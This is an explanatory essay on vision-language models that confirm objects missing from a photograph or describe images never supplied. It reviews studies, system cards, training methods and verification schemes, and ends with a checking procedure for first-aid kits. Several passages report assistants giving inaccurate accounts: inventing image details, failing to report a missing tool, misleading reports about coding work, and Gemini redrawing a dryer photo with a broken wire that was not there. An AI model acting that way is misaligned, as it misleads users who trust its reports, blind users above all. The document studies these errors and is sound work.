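In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) distinguish two errors. In an ordinary hallucination, the model has an image and adds or omits details. In what they call a mirage, the model describes an image nobody supplied, without expressing any doubt, and bases the rest of its answer on that description.

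The two errors need different responses. If the photograph never arrived, every tick is unsupported, including the correct ones, and the volunteer needs to upload it again. If the assistant misread the empty loop as scissors, uploading the photograph again may produce the same mistake, and the other nine ticks may be well founded.

To measure the first error, Asadi and colleagues wrote visual questions in 20 categories and supplied no images. The models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added instructions of a kind evaluators often use, the rate rose to 90–100% for most models.

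This average is far higher than the 9% OpenAI reported for GPT-5 Thinking. The questions and scoring differed, and OpenAI had trained its model on requests with missing images, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. They show that a low rate on one set of questions doesn't guarantee a low rate on another.

The invented details were often specific and included car licence plates and expiry dates. A checklist line such as "gauze within expiry date" could therefore get a precise but fictitious answer. When Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times to describe and diagnose each of five kinds of nonexistent medical image, diseases taken together were much more common in its answers than normal findings. Asking for a diagnosis may imply that something is wrong, much as a packing list implies that every item is present.

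*Mirage Probes* (2026) labels answers by asking the same question with and without the image and comparing the replies, because a reply given with the image doesn't by itself show whether the model used it. The labels are only approximate, since a model can use the image and still give the same answer. Without a photograph, for example, a model might assume that the kit is complete and tick all ten items on a checklist. With a photograph of the kit without scissors, a model that read it perfectly would change only one answer. The other nine would match even though the model had used the photograph for all of them.

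Only the line about the scissors is informative, because a yes both times would mean that the photograph had not corrected the model's assumption. But the volunteer doesn't know in advance which line that is, so the comparison is more useful to researchers, who can remove an item themselves, than to someone checking an unfamiliar kit.

### What the 2026 system cards test

The image tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), its *GPT-5.5 Instant* card and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) combine images with requests that the model should refuse, and measure whether the reply is safe. None of these tests removes the image or asks about an object that is not in the photograph, so a model could pass them all and still mark the missing scissors as present.

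OpenAI's deception tests for GPT-6 Astra cover misleading reports about coding work and cases where a search tool is unavailable. The search test resembles the deleted-image test because the model has to report that it lacks something it needs. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed to report the missing tool ten times as often as Astra did. This is encouraging, but an assistant that reports a missing tool may still misread a photograph.

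*Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a broader test of missing inputs, using 500 prompts with absent attachments or unfilled placeholders. Mythos avoided inventing the missing content 93.8% of the time, compared with 91.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. With 500 prompts per model, chance could account for this difference. The figures don't separate missing images from other missing content, and they don't cover objects missing from a photograph that was attached.

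For Google's models, Asadi and colleagues' results include Gemini 3 Pro, but they too concern missing images rather than missing objects.

Developers also measure errors in real conversations. OpenAI ran automated monitors over a large sample of conversations from before GPT-5.2's release and classed 1.6% of the model's production traffic as deceptive, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1. These rates combine invented citations, false reports about tools and several other problems.

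It would also miss many false confirmations. If a model mistakes the loop for scissors, scissors will be listed as present in both its reasoning and its answer. The answer is wrong but doesn't misrepresent the reasoning, so it doesn't meet OpenAI's definition of deception. The deception rate could therefore fall while the false confirmation rate stays the same.

### The fault that Gemini drew

Collins (2026) reported a user's experience with Google's Gemini in *‘I don't understand how this happens’*, published on the technology site TechRadar on 2 December. The user gave Gemini a photograph of a broken dryer and asked it to mark the fault with an arrow. Gemini returned an edited photograph showing a broken wire that was not in the original.

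Like FORGE's question about which part is missing, the request assumed a visible fault. This was reasonable because the dryer was broken, but a machine can fail without visible damage. A better reply would have been that the photograph showed no fault.

The edited picture makes this error harder to catch than a false sentence would. An arrow normally shows the user where to check, but it doesn't help if the assistant has also changed the picture. This may happen because the image generator redraws the whole picture instead of placing an arrow on top of it. The user has to compare the result with the original photograph or with the dryer itself.

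The equivalent in an inventory check would be an assistant that was asked to circle the scissors in a picture of a kit and drew scissors into the empty loop. The volunteer might then file the edited picture as proof that the kit was complete.

The case shows that an assistant in ordinary use can make this error, which could lead a user to pay for a replacement wire or a repair visit for the wrong fault. How often Gemini does this can't be judged from one case, and journalists are more likely to write about a strange failure than a routine success.

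### Users who cannot check by sight

Blind users were among the first to rely on these assistants every day. Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers by video, began testing an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4V in March 2023. By September, the trial had about 16,000 users, who together requested an average of 25,000 descriptions a day.

OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4V, a model now of historical interest only, was published that month. It included one tester's account of the assistant confidently naming an item that was not on the menu. Be My Eyes found that hallucinations became less frequent and less severe during the trial, but still warned users not to rely on the assistant to read prescriptions, check ingredients for allergens or cross the street.

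Errors like the one with the menu can be serious for blind users because they can't glance at the page to check, as a sighted diner could, and may learn of the mistake only when the waiter says that the dish doesn't exist. If the error concerns allergens, there may be no one to correct it before it does harm.

In a 2024 study, Alharbi and colleagues interviewed 26 blind people about how they check AI descriptions. Participants experimented with the tools, used touch and other senses, compared results across devices, and asked sighted people when it seemed worthwhile. Such interviews are good evidence of how people cope with errors, but they can only cover errors that participants discovered or suspected.

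These strategies work better for some checklist items than for others. A blind volunteer can feel whether the loop holds scissors, but not whether a packet of gauze has expired. Comparing two apps may not help either if both run on the same model, because both could make the same mistake.

### Why a wrong tick seldom leads to a report

Sighted users have a related problem, because a ticked box gives them no reason to look again. The volunteer will probably look for scissors that the assistant wrongly reports as missing, and so discover the mistake, but will close the kit without checking if the assistant wrongly ticks them.

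Someone may discover the error months later, when they need the scissors. They would naturally assume that somebody used the scissors and forgot to put them back. The photograph may no longer exist by then, and few people would think to blame the assistant.

The earlier example of 1,000 items shows how much this can distort a record of complaints. The model wrongly reported 49 present items as missing and confirmed 8 of the 20 absent ones, so false confirmations made up 14% of its errors. If users discovered all 49 false absence reports but only 2 of the 8 false confirmations, false confirmations would make up about 4% of the known errors. A manager reading the complaints would conclude that the assistant is too cautious, although it confirms 40% of absent items.

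The same selection can affect developers' tests. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, and found that it made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cautions that these cases are especially difficult and that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. The flagged conversations also exclude cases where an assistant wrongly confirmed an item and nobody noticed, so improvement on them is weak evidence of improvement at checking inventories.

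In *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, an October 2026 essay credited to Claude, Hetzscholdt makes a similar argument about incentives. Users notice and criticise a refusal, while an invented answer looks like success. Developers who respond mainly to complaints will hear more about an assistant that asks for another photograph than about one that ticks every item.

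To find the true rate in use, someone would have to open a random sample of kits and check the items the assistant had ticked. In the example, only 8 of the 939 ticks are false, so the checker would have to examine nearly 1,200 ticked items to find about ten false confirmations. To calculate the rate, the checker would also need to know how many missing items the assistant had caught.

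## Trials of training, second checks and external detectors

A trial of a remedy has to show both how much false confirmations fall and how much false reports of absence rise. Few papers report both rates, though readers can often calculate them from the published scores.

Developers can retrain the model, have it check its own answers, or connect it to another tool such as an object detector. Retraining requires access to the model's weights, but a user can try several of these self-checks with an ordinary assistant.

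### Training on pairs of answers

Preference tuning trains a model on pairs of answers to the same request, one of them marked as better. For a photograph of the first-aid kit without scissors, the better answer might be "The elastic loop is empty" and the worse one "The scissors are in the elastic loop." A common method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. For a better answer y⁺ and a worse answer y⁻, it minimises

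loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(y⁺) / p₀(y⁺)) − log(p(y⁻) / p₀(y⁻))])

Here p is an answer's probability under the model in training, p₀ is its probability under the original model, β controls how far the model can move from the original, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x). The loss falls as the faithful answer becomes more likely relative to the hallucinated one. Because the loss depends only on this difference, it can also fall while both answers become less likely. Success on the training pairs therefore doesn't guarantee better answers to plain yes/no questions.

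*Beyond Saying Less* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) tested several training methods on the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using AMBER, which includes both image descriptions and yes/no questions. Its caption score is the harmonic mean of the share of mentioned objects that are in the image and the share of objects in the image that the description mentions.

| Training | Caption score | Yes/no accuracy |
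|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 83.9% |
| DPO | 77.7% | 71.8% |
| mDPO (DPO variant) | 76.3% | 82.9% |
| SymMPO (DPO variant) | 75.5% | 85.4% |
| OPA-DPO (DPO variant) | 67.8% | 85.4% |
| SCAPO (their own method) | 82.8% | 87.4% |

Plain DPO improved the descriptions slightly but lowered yes/no accuracy by 12 points. The variants lowered it much less or not at all, so the loss isn't inevitable. Still, a developer who tested plain DPO only on descriptions would have shipped a model considerably worse at checklists.

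### Models that become faithful by saying less

DPO usually trains a model on a fixed set of answers. In on-policy training, the model writes new answers during training, a program scores them, and the model is adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. When Long and colleagues scored whole descriptions and penalised only hallucinations, the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated fell to 4%, but the descriptions covered far fewer of the real objects. DAPO, an existing on-policy method, cut the average number of facts in a detailed description from about 42 to 24. A volunteer who needs to know whether the scissors are there can't tell from a description that omits them.

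SCAPO instead scores each part of a sentence separately. A part gets +1 if it names a real object for the first time, −1 if it names any hallucinated object, and −0.1 if it names no object on the researchers' list. In "The kit holds gauze and tape, and scissors hang in the loop", the first part would get +1 and the second −1 if the scissors were hallucinated. A single score for the whole sentence would give the same value to the correct mention of gauze and the false mention of scissors.

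This scoring needs a complete answer key, so another model, Qwen3.6-27B, labelled 160 kinds of object as present or absent in each of 5,000 COCO photographs. The researchers then rewrote the instructions for difficult categories and checked 30 random labels per category, repeating the process until a sample contained no errors. Even when a sample of 30 contains no errors, the category's true error rate could still be nearly 10%. The labelling model was also told to mark an object absent whenever it was unsure, so the training may penalise correct mentions of objects that are hard to see.

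On test photographs labelled in the same way, SCAPO reduced the hallucinated share of mentioned objects from 11.8% to 9.4%, while coverage of the real objects rose from 50.5% to 69.6%. But the model also mentioned many more objects after training, so the total number of hallucinated objects did not fall. The figures imply about 6.8 hallucinated objects for every 100 objects actually in the photographs before training and 7.2 after.

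The gain on yes/no questions came mostly from a step that needs no training. Long and colleagues had the model describe the picture, then answer the question with both the picture and the description available. This raised the untrained model's accuracy from 83.9% to 86.9%, and SCAPO training added only another 0.5 points. Precision and recall both rose, and the published scores imply that the description and training together cut one error rate from 7.4% to 5.6% and the other from about 33% to 26%. Long and colleagues do not state which answer they count as positive, so it is unclear which is the false confirmation rate.

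### Judges that prefer detail

Preference tuning also depends on who chooses the better answer. Developers often use another vision-language model as the judge because it is cheaper than paying people. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (April 2026) found in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* that such judges tend to favour the more detailed answer even when the picture contradicts it.

In one example, the judge had to choose between two answers to a question about the name of a park. One correctly stated that the picture didn't show the name, while the other gave an invented name and said it was inscribed on a bench. The judge chose the invented name, although the same model, when asked the question directly, correctly answered that the picture didn't show one.

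On one benchmark, GPT-4o agreed with people's choices 66.5% of the time with the picture and 65.5% without it. Its accuracy was 59 points lower when people preferred the less detailed answer than when they preferred the more detailed one. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the gap was 41 points. GPT-4o's gap was still 45 points when the answers were equally long, so a preference for long answers explains only part of it. Both models are old, and newer judges may do better.

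A judge with this bias would probably rate "The scissors with blue handles are in the loop" higher than "I can't see any scissors." Preference tuning on its ratings could then teach a model to confirm missing items. This is inferred from the judges' behavior and was not measured in a trained model. Zou and colleagues' remedy, BIRCH, has the judge first correct the candidate answers against the picture and then compare them with the corrected version. It improved the judges' performance by up to 9.8%.

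### R-CoV's second look

Xie, Tonioni and colleagues (2026), in *R-CoV*, a paper from April, have a model check its own answer without retraining. With the missing scissors, the six steps would go as follows:

1. The model answers the question and reports that the scissors are there.
2. A language model extracts the objects named in the answer.
3. The vision-language model gives coordinates for a box around the scissors.
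4. The software draws the box on the photograph, and the model describes the contents of the box seven times.
5. The language model checks whether each description mentions scissors.
6. If too few descriptions do, the language model revises the answer.

The request in step 3 allows only four numbers as a reply, so the model has to draw a box even if there are no scissors. The request in step 4 gives the coordinates but not the object's name. In a published example, LLaVA-1.5 reported a handbag that wasn't there, then drew the box around a hand. None of its descriptions of the boxed area mentioned a handbag, so the system corrected the answer.

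Under the rule in step 6, Xie and colleagues reject an object only when fewer than 10% of the descriptions mention it, so a single mention in seven descriptions (14%) is enough to keep it. Raising the threshold to 20%, which requires two mentions, lowered LLaVA-1.5's average accuracy on POPE from 91.6% to 88.8%, because the system rejected more objects that were there.

The following counts are calculated from the published scores on a sample of POPE's adversarial questions, with 150 absent and 150 present objects.

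| Model | Absent objects confirmed: alone | With R-CoV | Present objects reported missing: alone | With R-CoV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 147 | 27 | 1 | 22 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 61 | 19 | 21 | 31 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 40 | 13 | 10 | 21 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3 | 6 | 40 | 32 |

For the three models from 2023, R-CoV removed most false confirmations but added some false absence reports. LLaVA-1.5 also became better at telling present objects from absent ones, with d′ rising from about 2.1 to 2.4. The newer Qwen2.5-VL already made few false confirmations, and R-CoV made it answer yes slightly more often. Its accuracy rose, but its d′ fell from about 2.7 to 2.5, so there is no sign that it became better at telling the two apart. The counts for Qwen2.5-VL are small, but this result is a good reason to test a second check on the model that will use it.

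In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to models that write out their reasoning. A detector looks for statements about the picture that the picture doesn't support, and the model rewrites only those. They report fewer unsupported statements with no loss of accuracy in the final answers.

The check depends on the accuracy of its detector. The best judge that Uppaal and colleagues tested, Claude 4 Sonnet, correlated at 0.69 with human ratings of whether the reasoning matched the picture. If a model keeps rewriting a statement until the detector accepts it, the process may also favour errors that the detector can't recognise. Uppaal and colleagues limit the number of attempts, mainly to save computing time.

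### Requiring a location

A stricter check accepts an object only if the model can mark it in the picture. *Seeing is Believing* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents VBackChecker, which takes a description and either outlines the matching pixels or rejects the description and explains why. Someone checking a kit could see at once whether the outline surrounds the scissors or an empty loop.

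On a test made up mostly of simple references to objects, VBackChecker rejected 81.3% of the absent objects and accepted 95.2% of the present ones. It did much worse on detailed descriptions written by 18 vision-language models, rejecting 64.1% of the false descriptions and accepting 60.9% of the true ones. The table applies these rates to 1,000 checklist items, 20 of them missing.

| Type of description | Missing items confirmed (of 20) | Present items reported missing (of 980) |
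|---|---|---|
| Simple | 3.7 | 47 |
| Detailed | 7.2 | 383 |

The two tests use different pictures, and a detailed description can be false because of a wrong colour or position as well as a missing object. The gap is still a reason to write "scissors" on a checklist rather than "blue-handled scissors in the upper left loop". VBackChecker also did worse when absent objects were plausible, with an accuracy on POPE of 99.3% for random objects and 70.3% for adversarial ones.

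Requiring a location does not help if the model outlines something for every description. GSVA, an earlier system that can also outline or reject objects, rejected only 0.5% of the false detailed descriptions. VBackChecker rejected 2.3% before its developers trained it on true descriptions and 500,000 false ones. It therefore learned to reject false descriptions from this training, and an ordinary assistant that supplies coordinates on request may have had little training of this kind.

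### Describing the photograph before reading the item

A checklist's wording can suggest that an item is present, so it may help to have the model record what it sees before reading the list. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (*What to Edit Next*, 2026) built such a check for the image-editing assistant in Alibaba's Qwen App. The assistant suggests edits such as "remove the hat", which make sense only if the picture contains a hat.

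Their verifier, a Qwen3-VL model with 30 billion parameters, first records the visible objects, people, text and regions. It then reads the suggestion and separates what must already be there from what the edit would add. An object counts as present only if the verifier briefly describes its location and appearance. Software takes the verdict from these structured entries rather than from a free-form explanation.

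The verifier caught 92.9% of suggestions that relied on something missing from the picture, compared with 61.6% for a check that read the suggestion and judged it in one pass. The published percentages imply that there were only about 110 suggestions of this kind, but the difference is far too large to be chance. For a checklist, this means a false confirmation rate of 7.1% instead of 38.4%. The verifier also wrongly rejected 0.6% of good suggestions, compared with 22.2% for the single pass.

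Wrong rejections would probably fall less on a checklist. A single-pass check may reject "add a hat" because the picture has no hat yet, but this mistake cannot arise when someone asks whether the scissors are in a kit. Zhang and colleagues' verifier also accepts a suggestion when it is uncertain or its output is unreadable, which keeps wrong rejections low. On a checklist, the same default would mark an item as present even though the check had not confirmed it.

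Zhang and colleagues compared the complete procedure with a single pass, so their results don't show the individual effects of describing the picture first, requiring a location and separating the two parts of each suggestion. *Beyond Saying Less* provides better evidence about the description alone, which raised accuracy by 3 points in its experiment. Neither trial used photographs of a packed kit.

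### Repeated checks and voting

Another approach is to run several checks, each without access to the others' results. *Passive Construction Site Safety Monitoring via Persona-Scaffolded Adversarial Chain-of-Thought VLM Verification* (Sriram, Mokaria and Singh, 2026) applies this to video from building sites. The system looks for hazards such as missing helmets, vests and gloves, and uses the same vision-language model three times.

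In the first pass, the model plays a field inspector and writes notes on the raw video. In the second, it plays a senior safety officer and writes notes using the video and an object detector's output, without seeing the inspector's notes. In the third, it compares both sets of notes with the detector's output, without seeing the video, and marks each worker's helmet, vest and gloves as present, absent or unclear.

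Sriram and colleagues report about 12% higher precision than with a single pass on 12 videos. The three of them judged the results themselves, knowing how the system worked, and they describe the review as informal. Precision also concerns the less important error for checklists. A flag often means that an item such as a glove is missing, so higher precision means fewer gloves wrongly reported missing. The review covered only the flags raised, so it gives no rate for missing gloves that the system passed as present.

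Simply asking the same question three times and taking the majority answer helps less than one might expect. If each check falsely confirms a missing item with probability p and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For p = 40%, this is 6.4% + 28.8% = 35.2%. If all three checks make the same errors, the rate stays at 40%. If p is above 50%, voting raises the error rate. A model that confirmed 56% of missing parts, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in MissingBench-Verified, would confirm 59% by majority vote.

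Requiring all three checks to be positive reduces false confirmations of missing items much more, but it also rejects many more items that are present. The table uses the earlier example of 1,000 items, in which the model confirms 40% of the 20 missing items and 95% of the 980 present ones.

| Rule for a tick | Errors | Missing items confirmed | Present items reported missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check says yes | – | 8.0 | 49 |
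| Two of three say yes | Independent | 7.0 | 7 |
| All three say yes | Independent | 1.3 | 140 |
| Either of the rules for three checks | Identical | 8.0 | 49 |

Majority voting mostly prevents false absence reports. Real results are likely to be closer to the last row than the calculation that assumes independence suggests, because each vote comes from the same model and the same photograph. In Ban and colleagues' test, most errors occurred both when the model answered the questions together and when it answered them one at a time. Checking with a new photograph from another angle, with a different model or by hand is more likely to produce different errors, though none of these trials measured how different.

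### Detector thresholds

Software that uses an object detector discards boxes whose confidence score falls below a threshold, so a higher threshold reduces false confirmations but increases false absence reports. Suppose raising the threshold cuts the false confirmation rate from 40% to 20% but raises the false absence rate from 5% to 15%. On the 1,000 items, the software then ticks 4 fewer missing items, but someone has to recheck 98 more items that are there. The change is worthwhile only if wrongly ticking one missing item is worse than about 25 needless rechecks.

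Sriram and colleagues set their detector's threshold low, at 0.15, because they consider a missed violation worse than a false alarm. That reasoning works when the detector detects the hazard itself, but when it detects helmets, a low threshold can cause missed violations, since a doubtful shape may count as a helmet on a worker who isn't wearing one. Their system partly guards against this by passing the scores to the vision-language model, with instructions to trust detections of at least 0.70 and to confirm those below 0.40 in the video.

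When a detector finds nothing, the item may be missing or the detector may have failed to recognise it. Sriram and colleagues instruct the model not to dismiss an inspector's reported hazard merely because the detector found nothing. A similar rule for inventories would be that a detector's empty result alone does not show that an item is missing.

Such a rule prevents false reports of missing items when the detector doesn't know an unusual item, but it can also leave a false tick in place when the detector was right. In MissingBench-Verified, an empty result was at most about twice as likely when a part was missing as when it was there. If 2% of items are missing, an empty result raises the chance that a given item is missing to only about 4%. That is enough reason for someone to look for the scissors, but too little evidence to report them missing.

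### Crops and reference images

Enlarging part of a photograph can reveal a small item, but it can also leave the item out. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *The Perceptual Bandwidth Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, describe the trade-off for models that turn every image into a fixed number of tokens. A view shows the item only if it includes the item's location and has enough detail to make it recognisable:

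P(item visible) = P(location in view) × P(enough detail)

For example, if a crop has a 60% chance of including the scissors and, if it does, a 90% chance of making them recognisable, it will show them recognisably only 54% of the time. A crop with no visible scissors is therefore weak evidence that they are missing. The evidence is much stronger if the crop clearly shows the loop that should hold them. Liu and colleagues' method, FOVEA, tries several candidate crops before choosing one, and they report consistent gains on high-resolution images.

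In Xie and colleagues' experiments with LLaVA-1.5, drawing a box on the whole photograph gave an average accuracy of 91.6% on POPE, compared with 87.0% with no second check. Cropping to the box reduced accuracy to 83.9%, which they attribute to the loss of context. MissingBench-Verified also includes a case in which a model wrongly attributed a part's absence to cropping when the part really was missing. It is therefore safer to keep the whole photograph available alongside any enlargement.

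A photograph of a complete kit gives the model something to compare with. *ADClaw*, from November 2026, uses such references for industrial inspection. In this system, which Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ADClaw*, built around the open model Qwen3.5-9B, the model writes short programs to test suspected defects. A program can outline each part, measure it and compare it with the corresponding part in images of normal products. For image features z and a set B of normal features, the basic measure of difference is

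d = 1 − (highest cosine similarity between z and any member of B)

with the result limited to the range from 0 to 1. A high value means that nothing similar appears in the normal images. But a patch can look normal and still be in the wrong place, so ADClaw also checks which parts are present and how they are arranged. In one example, it first suspected a missing screw. Its programs found all the expected parts, and a comparison of shapes then showed that a washer was broken.

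ADClaw detected "logical" defects, which break rules about which parts belong where, with an AUROC of 83.0% on one benchmark. The same model reached 78.4% when it chose from the same tools without writing programs. Across all defects in the benchmark, ADClaw did only modestly better than FastFlow, an older, conventional anomaly detector, scoring 84.1% against 81.3%.

Neither score gives the two error rates that a checklist user needs. On another benchmark, ADClaw judged whether products were defective with a balanced accuracy of 75.0%, up from 65.0% for the model alone. Its error rates on normal and defective products therefore averaged 25%, but Wu and colleagues do not report the two rates separately.

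ADClaw also requires people to organise and review the list of parts and the rules for each product, and to supply normal images. That would be practical for identical kits packed in foam trays, but less so for loose supplies that look different every time. Reference images don't always help, since they lowered most models' accuracy on the rendered views in FORGE.

### When to leave the answer to a person

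Abstention means giving no verdict when the evidence is too weak. ADClaw returns "insufficient evidence" when no valid measurement supports a decision, and the construction system can mark an item as unclear. An inventory system should send items with either result to a person instead of ticking them off.

The benefit depends on which items the assistant sends and how well the person checks them. If F is the false confirmation rate, a the share of false confirmations sent to a person, and r the share of those that the person catches, the remaining rate is

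F × (1 − a × r)

With F = 40%, a = 50% and r = 90%, the rate falls to 22%. If the assistant is confident about nearly all its errors, a is close to zero and even a perfect reviewer hardly lowers the rate. The confidence a model states in words may be a poor guide, since the model in Jiang and colleagues' podium scene was equally confident when right and when wrong.

The assistant can also use disagreement between checks to choose which items to send to a person. Suppose it runs three independent checks, ticks an item only if all three results are yes, and sends the item to a person if the results differ. In the example of 1,000 items, the person would receive about 154, and only 1.3 of the 20 missing items would be falsely ticked. If all three checks always made the same errors, the person would receive nothing and 8 missing items would be falsely ticked.

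None of the trials in this section measured how reliably people catch an assistant's false confirmations, so r is unknown. It could be low if a reviewer sees a long list of ticks and expects them to be right. Having the reviewer record what is in the kit before seeing the assistant's answers might prevent this, but that is also untested. Sriram and colleagues keep the first two passes separate for the same reason.

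Some items are worth checking by hand whatever the assistant reports. In the example, about one tick in 117 is false, so a check that always gives the right answer is worth doing if the harm from a missing item would outweigh the trouble of 117 checks. For an adrenaline injector it could well be that large, but for a spare roll of tape it probably would not.

### A checking procedure

The following procedure puts these results together for someone checking a kit with an ordinary assistant. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

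1. **Test the assistant on kits with known gaps.** Remove items yourself, photograph the kits before and after, and count false confirmations and false absence reports separately. R-CoV's opposite effects on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL show why results from another model aren't enough.
2. **Photograph the place where each item belongs.** Take a closer picture of small items, but keep the full view as well. The support for keeping the full view comes from R-CoV's cropping test on everyday photographs. The effect on inventories is untested.
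3. **Ask for a description before supplying the list.** This raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions by 3 points and reduced both kinds of error.
4. **Ask about one short item name at a time.** VBackChecker handled simple descriptions much better than detailed ones, though on different pictures. The benefit of asking singly varies between models, and its effect on false confirmations in inventories is untested.
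5. **Require a location and a brief description of the item's appearance for every yes.** Zhang and colleagues' verifier did this and missed far fewer absent objects than a single pass, but they did not test the requirement separately. Look at the location yourself, because GSVA shows that a system may mark a place for almost anything.
6. **Allow "absent", "cannot tell" and "no photograph received" as answers.** Whether this reduces false confirmations is untested, and many older models rarely chose an "unknown" option.
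7. **Repeat doubtful checks with a new photograph or a different model.** Treat any disagreement as a reason to look in the kit. The arithmetic supports this if the errors differ, but their independence is untested.
8. **Check critical items by hand, even when the assistant ticks them.** Include a random sample of the other ticks. The calculation of costs supports hand checks for critical items, but how many errors people catch in practice is untested.
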